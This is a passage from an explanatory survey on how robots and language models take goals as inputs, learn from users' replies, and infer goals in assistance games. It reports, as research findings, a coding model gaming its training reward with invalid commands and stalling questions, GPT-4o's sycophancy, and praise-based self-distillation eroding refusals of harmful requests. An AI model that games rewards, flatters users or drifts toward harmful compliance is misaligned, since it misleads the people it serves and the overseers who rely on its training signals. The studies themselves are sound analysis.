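Physical Intelligence's model π0.7 accepts both. It is a vision-language-action model, which starts from a network trained on images and text and learns to output robot movements. A second model turns the current instruction into pictures of how the scene should look shortly afterwards, and redraws them at least every four seconds. The input also describes how the task is performed: how long it takes, how good the performance is on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether it contains a mistake. The training data includes failures and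 clumsy attempts with these labels attached, and in use the engineers always request a 5 with no mistakes. In a laundry-folding test, adding lower-quality demonstrations could make the model worse without the labels, but with them it kept improving. So a goal input can cover how a task is performed, but only the aspects that someone has labelled, and none of these labels includes a reason.

*AnySlot* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the format of a goal can matter when a task has many similar targets. A robot had to put an object into one particular slot of a tray, which the instruction might describe as the most stable compartment. An image generator paints a blue sphere on the correct slot in the camera picture. The system works out the sphere's position in three-dimensional space and adds it to the view from every camera. The policy, a version of the earlier model π0.5,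 always receives the same instruction, to follow the blue sphere. It placed the object correctly in almost 90% of trials on average across nine kinds of instruction. Given only the verbal instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 18% of trials on one kind and 0% on the other eight.

The comparison somewhat overstates the sphere's advantage. The language-only version had trained on instructions that gave a row and a column, but the test used other kinds of wording. The image generator could handle these because its training was much broader. When a human expert chose the slot, success rose to about 97%, so most of the remaining errors came from interpreting the instruction. In the kitchen, the generator might correctly interpret "somewhere I can reach", but the policy that moves the arm would receive only a blue sphere.

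### Correcting a robot by talking to it

A policy that accepts language lets people correct the robot during a task. *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu et al., 2024) splits the robot's control into two networks. The high-level policy takes recent camera images and outputs a short instruction, such as "pick up the bag", about every four seconds. The low-level policy turns that instruction and the current images into movements. When a person says "move a bit to the left", those words replace the high-level policy's instruction, and the robot responds at once.

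The system also saves the person's words with the images from that moment and the two seconds before. Later training teaches the high-level policy to issue the same correction in similar situations, while the low-level policy stays frozen. The robot packed items into a bag, prepared trail mix and wiped sweets off a plate, with 20 trials per evaluation. Live corrections raised success by 15 to 50 percentage points, depending on the task and the stage. After the extra training, the robot kept gains of 15 to 45 points with nobody speaking, and the high-level policy began to issue instructions like "open the gripper wider" on its own.

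This kind of learning is closer to the shelf robot's than to the revising robot's. The high-level policy learns which words go with which view, but it doesn't infer why the person spoke. Shi and colleagues also stress that the method depends on a low-level policy that responds properly to many different commands.

Ai and colleagues extended the idea to whole tasks. A person talked π0.7 through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task that was not in its robot training data, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then used the recorded instructions to train a high-level policy to take over the person's role. On five tasks, the robot did roughly as well with this policy as with a human coach, and nobody had to demonstrate any movements.

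In *CoachSI*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the person with a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. They had noticed that robots often stall partway through a long task, for example after picking up a mug, even though they can do the next step when asked. In simulated kitchens, the model acts as a coach. It uses the camera images to pick the next unfinished step from a written list and gives that step to the policy as an instruction, but it never controls the arm. When a coached attempt succeeds, the method replaces the step-by-step instructions in the record with the instruction for the whole task. This is hindsight relabelling in words, and it teaches the policy to carry out the whole task from that one instruction.

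Training on relabelled data from coached attempts raised the robot's success rate without a coach from 47.4% to 59.3% across 18 long tasks. Training on the robot's own unaided successes raised it to 51.9%, and training on coached data without the relabelling raised it to 51.7%. Using the coach during the test, without any training, lowered success to 41.9% because the coach also interrupted attempts that would have worked. The coach used for the 59.3% result read a text description of the simulated scene. With a coach that saw only camera images, the success rate was 56.8%.

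Tao and colleagues found that naming the correct next step made a stalled robot 4.6 times as likely to complete it. The completion rate rose by 10.5 percentage points, from roughly 3% to 13%, so most robots remained stalled. These figures support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that the robots had the skills and needed only to be told the next step.

### A different instruction in the same scene

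Coaching depends on the robot changing what it does when the instruction changes. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Encoded but Not in Control* by changing only the instruction. They used ten simulated scenes from the LIBERO-Object benchmark, each with six visible groceries and a basket. If the usual instruction was "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket", they might ask for the milk instead, which was visible, within reach and in the training data.

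They tested four policies. π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 are vision-language-action models. FastWAM and LingBot-VA are world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will look next. With the usual instructions, each policy succeeded in at least 98% of trials. The table shows the percentage of trials with each outcome when the instruction named a different object. "Went for" means that the arm made a committed approach to the object or tried to handle it.

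| Setting | Policy | Went for requested object | Finished task with it | Went for original object | Finished task with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
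| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

In simulation, the arms went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the object named in the instruction in 0.5% to 13.0%. The real robots did much the same. The arms usually picked up the wrong item and delivered it to the basket, so the failures weren't due to clumsiness or confusion.

The policies had only partly stopped using language. They seem to rely on it most when they can't infer the task from the scene. When Jiang and colleagues swapped every object name for a random noun, π0.5 still completed the original LIBERO-Object task in 96.6% of trials. Given instructions from a generator that could produce nonsense like "Please inspect the hollow volcano carefully," FastWAM still put the right groceries in the basket 87.0% of the time, though the other three policies dropped to between 49.2% and 64.9%. In another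 part of the benchmark, where the tasks differ in their goals, nonsense reduced success from about 97% to between 4.0% and 12.0%.

### The requested object is in the network

Jiang and colleagues trained *linear probes* on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 to test whether the new request had reached the network. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a piece of information from a network's internal activity, while the network itself stays unchanged. For each combination of scene and instruction, the researchers averaged the activity at the positions of the instruction's words and trained the probe to identify the requested object from that average. The probe was almost always right on examples held back from training, which showed that the network had encoded the request for milk even though the arm still went for the ketchup.

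This rules out one explanation, that the object's name is lost as it enters the network. It shows little more, because the instructions differed only in that name and the probe read from the positions where the name had entered. A probe can also detect information that the network never uses.

To study how instructions affect the network before the robot moves, Jiang and colleagues decoded the actions that each layer was heading towards. Changing the instruction altered these actions, with nonsense sentences having the largest effect and requests for another visible object the second largest. But the measure gives only the size of the change, not whether it moves the arm towards the requested object, and the results come from a single successful run per policy.

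The attention analysis estimated how much each kind of input contributes when the network generates an action. It combines how strongly the action-generating part attends to an input with the size of the signal the input passes on. On the real robots, the instruction accounted for 9.7% of the total in π0.5 and 13.5% in GR00T N1.7, and camera images and the robot's own position made up the rest. The instruction's share was higher in the LIBERO simulations, at roughly 26% to 28% for π0.5 and 19% to 23% for GR00T N1.7. These shares alone don't explain the failure, because a quarter isn't negligible and a single word can decide a task. A clearer sign is that when the request changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, the attention from the words naming the target stayed on the tomato sauce, and π0.5 grasped it both times.

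Jiang and colleagues also compared π0.5 before and after fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a general model to particular tasks. Its internal representations of the instructions were grouped by the requested object before fine-tuning, but afterwards the middle layers grouped them mainly by scene. These analyses don't prove what causes the failure, because the researchers didn't alter the internal activity to see whether the arm would then follow the instruction.

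### Why the goal input can lose control

The dishwasher lessons suggest a likely cause. When every training scene comes with a single instruction, the scene determines the goal, so *g* = *h*(*o*) for some function *h*. The policy then becomes

π(*a* | *o*, *g*) = π(*a* | *o*, *h*(*o*))

and the right-hand side depends on the observation alone. A network that follows the instruction and a network that recognises the scene fit all the demonstrations equally well, just as "lower left shelf" and "within her reach" did in the old kitchen. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InstructMove*, make the same point about tests: if only one object in a scene is a plausible target, a robot can succeed without using the instruction.

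Policies can also learn the reverse shortcut. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes policies that respond to both words and images but fail to combine them, and the instruction triggers a stored movement. A robot with this fault, told to "put the mug away" in the rebuilt kitchen, would reach for the old shelf. Because training can produce either shortcut, giving a policy a goal input doesn't guarantee that the goal controls what it does.

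Jiang and colleagues tested a narrow range of situations. Every replacement request used the same sentence with a different object in it, and every task was to put one item in a basket. They used ten simulated scenes and six real ones, and the real ones were different arrangements of the same six objects. The policies tested in simulation had also been fine-tuned on the benchmark, where the scene alone reveals the task. The percentages may be quite different for other tasks or for policies with more varied training. But *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) had already found the same failure in other leading vision-language-action models, and proposed a repair that amplifies the difference an instruction makes to the predicted action.

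Some results are more encouraging. Zhao and colleagues report that after training on scenes where only the words identify the target, π0.5 found requested objects of new kinds almost as well as familiar ones. Ai and colleagues asked π0.7 to reverse a habit from its training data by putting the rubbish in the dish bin and the dishes in the rubbish, which it did much more reliably than their earlier models. They also asked it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when all its training examples went the other way. The robot couldn't do this from words alone and needed generated pictures of the result.

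## Updating a deployed model from its users' replies

If a system takes its goal as an input, a new instruction changes that goal only while the instruction remains in the input. To make a correction last, someone has to train it into the model's weights. Chatbot users supply huge numbers of corrections without being asked. Jin, Xu and colleagues used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, for *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025). About 27% of the messages opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. Another 27% asked for a better attempt and gave some idea of what was wrong, 5% just repeated the request, and 1% expressed praise.

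Few of these replies look like ratings. A reply such as "Could you provide more details?" has no score, so a training method needs some way to turn it into a change in the weights.

### Rescoring the old answer

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* relies on the model's existing ability to learn from a reply within a conversation. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training repeats these steps:

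1. The model receives the conversation so far, *x*, and writes an answer, *y*.
2. The user replies with a message, *o*.
3. The program adds *o* to the original prompt, with a note that this is a future message from the user and should guide the answer.
4. The model recalculates the probability of each token in its old answer. It doesn't write a new one.
5. Training makes a token more likely if its probability rose in step 4, and less likely if it fell.

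The size of each change depends on the token's advantage, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

A(*i*) = ln [ π(*yᵢ* | *x*, *o*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎) / π(*yᵢ* | *x*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎) ]

Here *yᵢ* is the token at position *i*, and *y*₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the answer before it. Suppose the user who wanted only a YES or a NO was objecting to the answer "YES, water is wet". If the comma had a probability of 0.6 before the objection and 0.05 after it, its advantage is ln(0.05/0.6) = −2.48. If "YES" rose from 0.3 to 0.6, its advantage is ln(0.6/0.3) = +0.69. Training then discourages the comma and encourages the "YES", whereas a thumbs-down on the whole answer would have counted against both.

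Distillation means training one model to match another's probabilities. Researchers call this method *self-distillation* because the model is trained, without seeing the user's reply, to match the probabilities it calculates when it does see the reply. The probabilities calculated with the reply stay fixed during each update. Otherwise, training could also reduce the difference between the two sets of probabilities by teaching the model to ignore replies.

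A reply on an unrelated subject should not change the model. When a user who had asked for an email followed up with "What is 27*4?", the advantages were close to zero. But changes of subject sometimes produced slightly positive advantages, mostly on tokens the model had been unsure about. The method therefore sometimes reinforces a response as if the user had been satisfied, when they may have given up.

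### Gains in chat and a loss on hard prompts

The experimenters trained four models on 14,000 real conversations containing about 50,000 replies. The conversations came from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat filtered for signs of feedback. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the models being trained learned from reactions to other models' answers, which only approximates the procedure above. The table shows the four models' scores before and after training.

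| Model | Chat (AlpacaEval 2.0) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Hard maths and coding prompts (ArenaHard-v2) | Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
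| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Qwen3-4B gained most in chat but lost about an eighth of its score on hard prompts. The paper attributes the loss to smaller models interpreting replies less reliably. The choice of conversations also mattered. When trained on 14,000 random WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points in chat instead of 2.6, and its score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the recorded answers halved its chat score, so the gains didn't come from copying them. But AI judges graded the chat, hard-prompt and writing tests, and no test measured whether the training served the people who wrote the replies.

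Further experiments used simulated users with particular tastes, such as one who liked concise, casual summaries for beginners. After 50 exchanges with this user, an AI judge preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85% of the time, and after 200 exchanges more than 95%. When a simulated user's preference reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new one.

That resembles the revising robot, but the lasting revision happens in the training loop. If the company stops training, the weights keep the last style they learned, with no record of why the user wanted it. The method also doesn't determine how widely a lesson applies. Someone who asks for a more formal work email may want all their work emails to be formal, or only this one because it's going to a difficult client.

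### The user's hidden reward

The paper also offers a theoretical reason to expect self-distillation to serve the user. Suppose the user gets a reward *r*(*x*, *y*, *o*) from answer *y* followed by reply *o*, and call the average over the replies they might send *r*(*x*, *y*). The argument needs two assumptions. One is that users are noisily rational about what they write back, so replies that bring more reward are more likely:

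P(*o* | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*o* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*, *o*))

The other is that the model responds to the reply as Bayes' rule would require:

π(*y* | *x*, *o*) ∝ π(*y* | *x*) · P(*o* | *x*, *y*)

The second assumption turns the ratio π(*y* | *x*, *o*) / π(*y* | *x*) into P(*o* | *x*, *y*) / P(*o* | *x*), and the first turns that into exp(*r*(*x*, *y*, *o*)) / Z(*x*, *y*), where Z makes the probabilities of all the replies add up to 1. Taking logarithms and averaging over replies gives the advantage of a whole answer:

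average advantage = *r*(*x*, *y*) − ln Z(*x*, *y*)

The paper concludes that self-distillation can be seen as maximising the user's hidden reward, up to the normalising term ln Z. It calls its assumptions clearly idealised, because a neural network doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule.

The normalising term weakens the conclusion further, because it depends on the answer. Suppose one answer is worth 5 more to the user than another, whatever the user writes back. Its reward is 5 higher, but so is ln Z, so the two answers get the same advantage. Under the first assumption, the user would reply to both answers in the same way, so the replies contain no information about which was better. Self-distillation can therefore learn only about benefits and harms that affect what users write next.

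### Praise that wore down refusals

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* warns that the method can't distinguish well-meaning replies from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) later found that even well-meaning replies can cause harm. The researchers gave Qwen3-14B 20 harmful requests, all of which it initially refused or answered safely. A simulated user accepted and praised the refusals, for instance writing "I appreciate the clear and firm response". The researchers trained the model on these replies over many rounds, and each updated model rescored its own answers in the next round.

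Although the user had approved of refusing, the model's rate of compliance with 440 other harmful requests rose from 31% to as much as 55%. It reached 64% in a variant where the model could already see the user's message when it wrote its training answers.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that any added message slightly shifts the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens, where much of a model's safety training takes effect, and that repeated rounds amplify the shift. Adding the word "Excellent" every time had a similar effect, but adding "Do not help with my request" did not. The effect grew with model size across six models. The results cover only two model families and an unusually narrow set of training requests. Specially selected harmless requests caused the problem, but randomly chosen ones didn't. The researchers reported the training stage with the worst safety scores, after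 excluding models that had begun to produce nonsense. The percentages therefore indicate how far the drift can go, and ordinary training on varied conversations may cause much less drift.

### Keeping the corrected answer

Other methods extract something more explicit from what users do. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code completion system at the Chinese technology company Tencent that keeps the corrected answer itself. When the model suggests code at the cursor, the program records the text before and after that point. It waits until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, then takes whatever code now fills the gap as the right answer. A second language model trims this code to the length of a single suggestion, and further checks remove faulty code and passwords. The completion model then learns to produce the trimmed code from the original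 context.

Programmers at Tencent accepted 25.7% of suggestions at first and 35.7% after five months of improvements to this process. External users accepted 25.0% of the earlier model's suggestions and 37.6% of Echo's. The AI-written share of all code also rose among external users, from 36.1% to 40.6%, so the higher acceptance rate can't be due entirely to the model making only the safest suggestions.

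Each training example stores an outcome without the reason for it. The external results suggest that thousands of these examples can still teach a model habits that work in unfamiliar projects. But Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the code a programmer leaves may be a temporary compromise. If someone disables a failing check to meet a deadline, Echo may treat that as the right answer.

Jin and colleagues also train on corrected answers, but they have the model write them. In the first of their two methods, called user-guided rewrites, the model revises an answer using the user's complaint. They then train the model with direct preference optimisation, using the revision as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. An AI judge compared Llama-3.1-8B's answers with ChatGPT's original answers to the same users. Llama won 32.5% of the comparisons before training and 52.0%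 after it. A control model that rewrote its answers without seeing the complaints reached 46.3%, so only about 6 points of the 19.5-point gain depended on what users had said. The gains also depended on a separate reward model that discarded poor rewrites and low-quality conversations. Without this filter, the improvement on the same kind of test was only 2.5 points.

### Keeping the user's preference

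Jin and colleagues' other method is for requests that receive no useful reply from the user. It summarises the user's past conversations in a short *persona*, which might record that the user likes statistics and concrete evidence. The model writes 64 answers to each request, a reward model scores them using the persona, and the model is trained to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. In a study with ten people, participants preferred the resulting model to the original in 74.0% of comparisons. They preferred the model trained on user-guided rewrites to the original in 72.6%.

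A persona works like the goal input of a goal-conditioned policy, and it states a user's preferences in words the user could check. But it records what the user has tended to ask for, and it may not include their reasons.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains preferences into an AI agent's weights while people use it. A second language model, the judge, reads each reply and extracts up to two signals. The *evaluative* signal rates the agent's last action +1, −1 or 0 by majority vote. The *directive* signal is a hint about what the agent should have done, which the judge writes only if the reply contains a useful correction. "You should have checked the file first" yields both signals, while "thanks, looks good" yields only a rating. The hint then serves the same purpose as the user's message in self-distillation. Because a bad hint can destabilise training, the method picks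 the hint that best fits what the model might already have written and limits how much any token can change.

This caution seems sensible. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026), agents wrote hints about their own past attempts, and roughly a third of the hints were wrong or empty.

Wang and colleagues tested their method on a simulated student, teaching assistant and teacher who shared one model. They counted the sessions until the model satisfied each user's preference from the first message, three times in a row. Using both votes and hints took 10.3 sessions on average, compared with 14.1 for votes alone and 29.7 for hints alone. A system that kept written notes about the users and left the weights unchanged took 14.5. When each user had a separate model, the notes and the training both took about 15 sessions.

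The preferences in this test were superficial. The student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, which meant no bold text or numbered lists. The assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!" A model can satisfy all three without helping anyone learn. The test shows that an agent can quickly pick up a style from conversation, but not whether the agent learned what the style was for.

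### Treating the comment as an input

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, keep something more general, namely the relationship between answers and the comments they receive. They put the comment before the question and train the model to produce the answer that earned it. This resembles hindsight relabelling, because even a terrible answer is a good example of how to earn the comment "incoherent and incomplete". In use, the model receives the comment that someone would like its answer to deserve. With a favourable comment *c*⁺, the ideal result of training is

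π(*y* | *x*, *c*⁺) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) · P(*c*⁺ | *x*, *y*)

where π₀ is the original model and the last term is the chance that answer *y* would receive that comment. In a second stage, the model answers with favourable comments as input, collects new comments on the results and trains on those.

On a set of 500 maths problems, the trained model answered 68.5% correctly when given praise as input and 17.1% when given harsh criticism. Across five maths benchmarks, it averaged 38.7%, compared with 27.0% for the original model and 38.4% for a model trained on numerical scores with a standard method. GPT-5-nano, a small language model, wrote all the comments. The trained model's average accuracy was 2.5 points lower when GPT-5-nano imitated the vaguer comments of ordinary users instead of those of a professional reviewer.

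The comment is an input, so nobody has to decide in advance whether "correct but long-winded" is good or bad. However, the formula favours answers that would receive praise, whether or not they deserve it. If reviewers praise a confident mistake, asking for an answer that would be praised makes that mistake more likely. When the desired comments mentioned conciseness, answers also kept getting shorter, probably because short answers earned praise for being concise and training on them shortened the next ones. Luo and colleagues had to remove the comments about conciseness.

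### Approval in place of benefit

Suppose the woman's physiotherapist has told her to raise her arm a little every day. If a robot hands her every mug, she gives it a thumbs-up each time, while her shoulder grows stiffer. Her ratings are sincere and the robot reads them correctly, but they measure her approval at that moment, and the harm appears weeks later.

OpenAI had this problem on a large scale in April 2025. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please *sycophancy*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes,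 this weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, but none of those it required before release measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to some users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response. The A/B test partly repeated the mistake in the training, because its measures included ratings, and a model that had learned to win approval would naturally do well on those.

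OpenAI's account doesn't prove that the ratings caused the problem. The company described it as an early assessment, said the ratings had "likely" amplified the shift, and noted that each change had looked beneficial by itself. It didn't report retraining the model without the ratings, which would have tested the explanation directly. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block launches over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good.

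The explanation is plausible because paid labellers' comparisons can have the same effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how a reward model can learn to reward agreement if people tend to prefer answers that accept their premises. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model agree more, even when the premise is false. *Position* (2026), which argues for language models that serve users' well-being, discusses reports of consequences more serious than flattery, in which people became increasingly detached from reality while a chatbot kept affirming their interpretation of events. Training on users' replies could even favour answers that make users easier to please by changing what they want.

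### Products that learn from live use

Companies have continued to train on what users do. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, collects users' responses to its Composer model and can release a retrained version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that in A/B tests the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Whether an edit stays is better evidence of benefit than a thumbs-up, because the programmer has had time to find its faults.

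The model also learned to exploit two loopholes in its training. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor closed the first loophole by counting invalid commands as failures, and the second by changing the reward after noticing that the model was making fewer edits.

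Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are more likely to be caught in a live product than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get things done and will complain. That is reasonable for a broken command, which annoys the user immediately, but much less reassuring for flattery, which users enjoy. Cursor discovered even the excessive questions through monitoring, and it doesn't mention complaints.

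Approval can also rise for the innocent reason that a model makes fewer bad suggestions, which the approval rate alone doesn't show. An earlier Cursor model for completing code made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if users had the same opportunities to receive suggestions, they accepted about as many as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

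Some products optimise for attention directly. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 generations of Meta's social chatbots, which the company trained to increase how widely and deeply people engaged with them. The team tried to predict signals such as a "love" reaction or whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, but these were so noisy that it took the main reward from trained annotators, who ranked answers by how engaging they were. In week-long A/B tests, the best versions raised the breadth of engagement by 8.8% and its depth by 19.4%. These figures don't show whether people were better off for talking longer. *AIGQ* (2026) reports that daily updates from customers' clicks made search suggestions on the shopping site Taobao more likely to attract clicks, which also doesn't show whether customers were better off.

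Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as AI agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That feedback would better reflect what users need, at least when faults show up before users judge the result.

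## Keeping the goal uncertain and inferring it while acting

A system trained on ratings or replies is rewarded for what people say about its work, so it can score well just by pleasing them. In an *assistance game*, the reward depends on whether the result serves the person's goal, which the assistant doesn't know at the start and has to infer while helping.

Alan Fern and colleagues published an early version of this approach in 2014, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues followed in 2016 with *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. Russell's *2020 Progress Report* for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which he directs at Berkeley, presents the idea as a new model for the whole field. In this model, the machine's objective is to help people bring about the future they prefer. The machine is explicitly uncertain about what they prefer and treats their behaviour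 as evidence.

### The rules of the game

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define an assistance game with these parts:

- states *s*, such as the position of every mug in the kitchen
- two sets of actions, one for the person (*h*) and one for the assistant (*a*)
- reward parameters θ, meaning whatever information defines the goal, which only the person knows
- a shared reward R(*s*, *h*, *a*; θ), which depends on what both of them do
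- a prior, the probability of each starting state and goal before anyone acts.

There is also a rule for how actions change the state, and a discount γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The two players try to maximise the same expected return:

J = E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ · R(*sₜ*, *hₜ*, *aₜ*; θ) ]

The sum runs over time steps, and E averages over the goals in the prior and over random outcomes. The person chooses actions knowing θ. The assistant can use only the history of states and actions, which provides evidence about θ.

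In the kitchen, θ might be "within her reach". The woman can put a mug away herself, point, or take down a mug that the robot has misplaced. Each action changes the kitchen and gives the robot evidence about θ. Because she knows the robot is learning, she may put a mug where the robot will learn the most from it, even if another place would be slightly handier.

Finding the best strategy for both players at once is hard, so most researchers fix a human model and look for the best assistant to go with it. The assistant can then treat the woman as part of its environment, because the human model gives the probability of each of her possible actions under each goal. This leaves a planning problem for one agent in which part of the state is hidden, called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The assistant can summarise everything it has seen as a belief about θ, which it updates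 by Bayes' rule. But to plan well, it has to consider how each action might change its future beliefs, and there are soon too many possibilities to calculate exactly.

### Learning first or helping while learning

Rohin Shah and colleagues compared this approach with ordinary reward learning in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). Reward learning has two modules, one that estimates what the person wants and one that acts on the estimate. In an assistance game, a single policy does both, so its plans can take into account what it expects to learn later. Their example is a robot that has to bake a pie while the only person who knows the right filling is busy. The robot can make the dough, which every pie needs, and leave the filling until the person is free.

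Suppose the kitchen robot has eight mugs to put away and considers two shelves equally likely to be right. A mug scores +1 on the right shelf and −1 on the wrong one. If the robot stops learning and acts on its current estimate, it can only guess, and its average score is 0 whichever shelf it picks. If it unloads the mugs onto the worktop and waits for her to put one away, it can then place the other seven correctly, for a total of +8 minus a penalty for the delay. A two-module system could also wait if someone programmed it to, or it could go back to learning after each mug. But its planner would assign no value to waiting, because it treats the current estimate as final.

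### Why trial and error taught the assistant to do nothing

Until recently, researchers had solved only small assistance games, with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one in Minecraft. The person sees the plan of a house as a transparent overlay. The assistant can't see the plan or talk to the person, so it has to infer the plan from what the person builds. The building area has 1,100 positions, and there are ten block types, counting air, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Placing or breaking a block earns +1 if it brings the building closer to the plan and −1 if it takes the building further from it, whichever player does it.

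The researchers first tried PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. An assistant trained this way, with a memory of past events, built 0.0% of the house. With these rewards, placing a block increases the reward on average only if the chance of being right is above one half, and an untrained assistant is almost always wrong. Early in training, it therefore learns mainly that building loses points, so it builds little or nothing. The rewards are also very noisy, because they include the results of the person's actions, which the assistant barely controls. PPO has to use this one noisy signal to learn both how to predict the house and how to act on the prediction.

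The best of many PPO variants built 7.2% of the house. It received extra training to place the correct blocks, and its reward counted only its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such a reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

### Predicting the goal and then planning

AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It builds on AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by simulating possible continuations of a game, a method known as tree search. In chess, a program can calculate exactly what position follows a move. In an assistance game, the next state depends on what the person does, and the reward depends on a goal the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict both. The network reads the history so far and has four outputs, called heads:

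| Head | What it predicts | How the search uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which assistant actions are promising | To decide what to try first |
| Value | The total reward still to come | To score the point where a simulation stops |
| Goal | The probability of each block type at each position | To estimate the reward for an action |
| Human action | What the person will probably do next | To simulate the person |

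To choose an action, the program runs many short simulations:

1. It picks an assistant action that has scored well in earlier simulations, or that looks promising and has had few tries.
2. It draws a human action at random from the predicted probabilities.
3. It works out the resulting state and estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted goals.
4. It continues until it reaches a situation it hasn't simulated before, scores that situation with the value head, and uses the result to update the scores of the actions that led there.

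The average in step 3 makes the assistant cautious where it is unsure. If the goal head gives stone a 70% chance at some position, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. At 40%, it is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the assistant does better working elsewhere. The goal predictions also change after each simulated human action, so the search can account for what the assistant would learn by waiting.

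In training, the assistant plays thousands of games with a simulated person. The goal head learns from the true plans, the human-action head from what the simulated person did, and the policy head from the choices the search made. Once trained, the assistant did not need the search. It built 27.3% of the house using the policy head alone and 27.0% with the search. Without memory, it contributed nothing.

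This makes AssistanceZero a version of the revising robot. As it helps, it updates its estimate of the goal after each thing the person does, without changing its weights.

### Results with simulated and real builders

The table combines two experiments with different simulated people. Both used houses that the assistants hadn't seen in training. Autocomplete predicts the person's next action and takes it when confident. The imitation-trained assistant started from the same network and then learned to copy an experienced player who had helped people build.

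| Simulated person | Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower builder | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Slower builder | Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Slower builder | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Faster builder | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Faster builder | Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
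| Faster builder | Imitation-trained | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Faster builder | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

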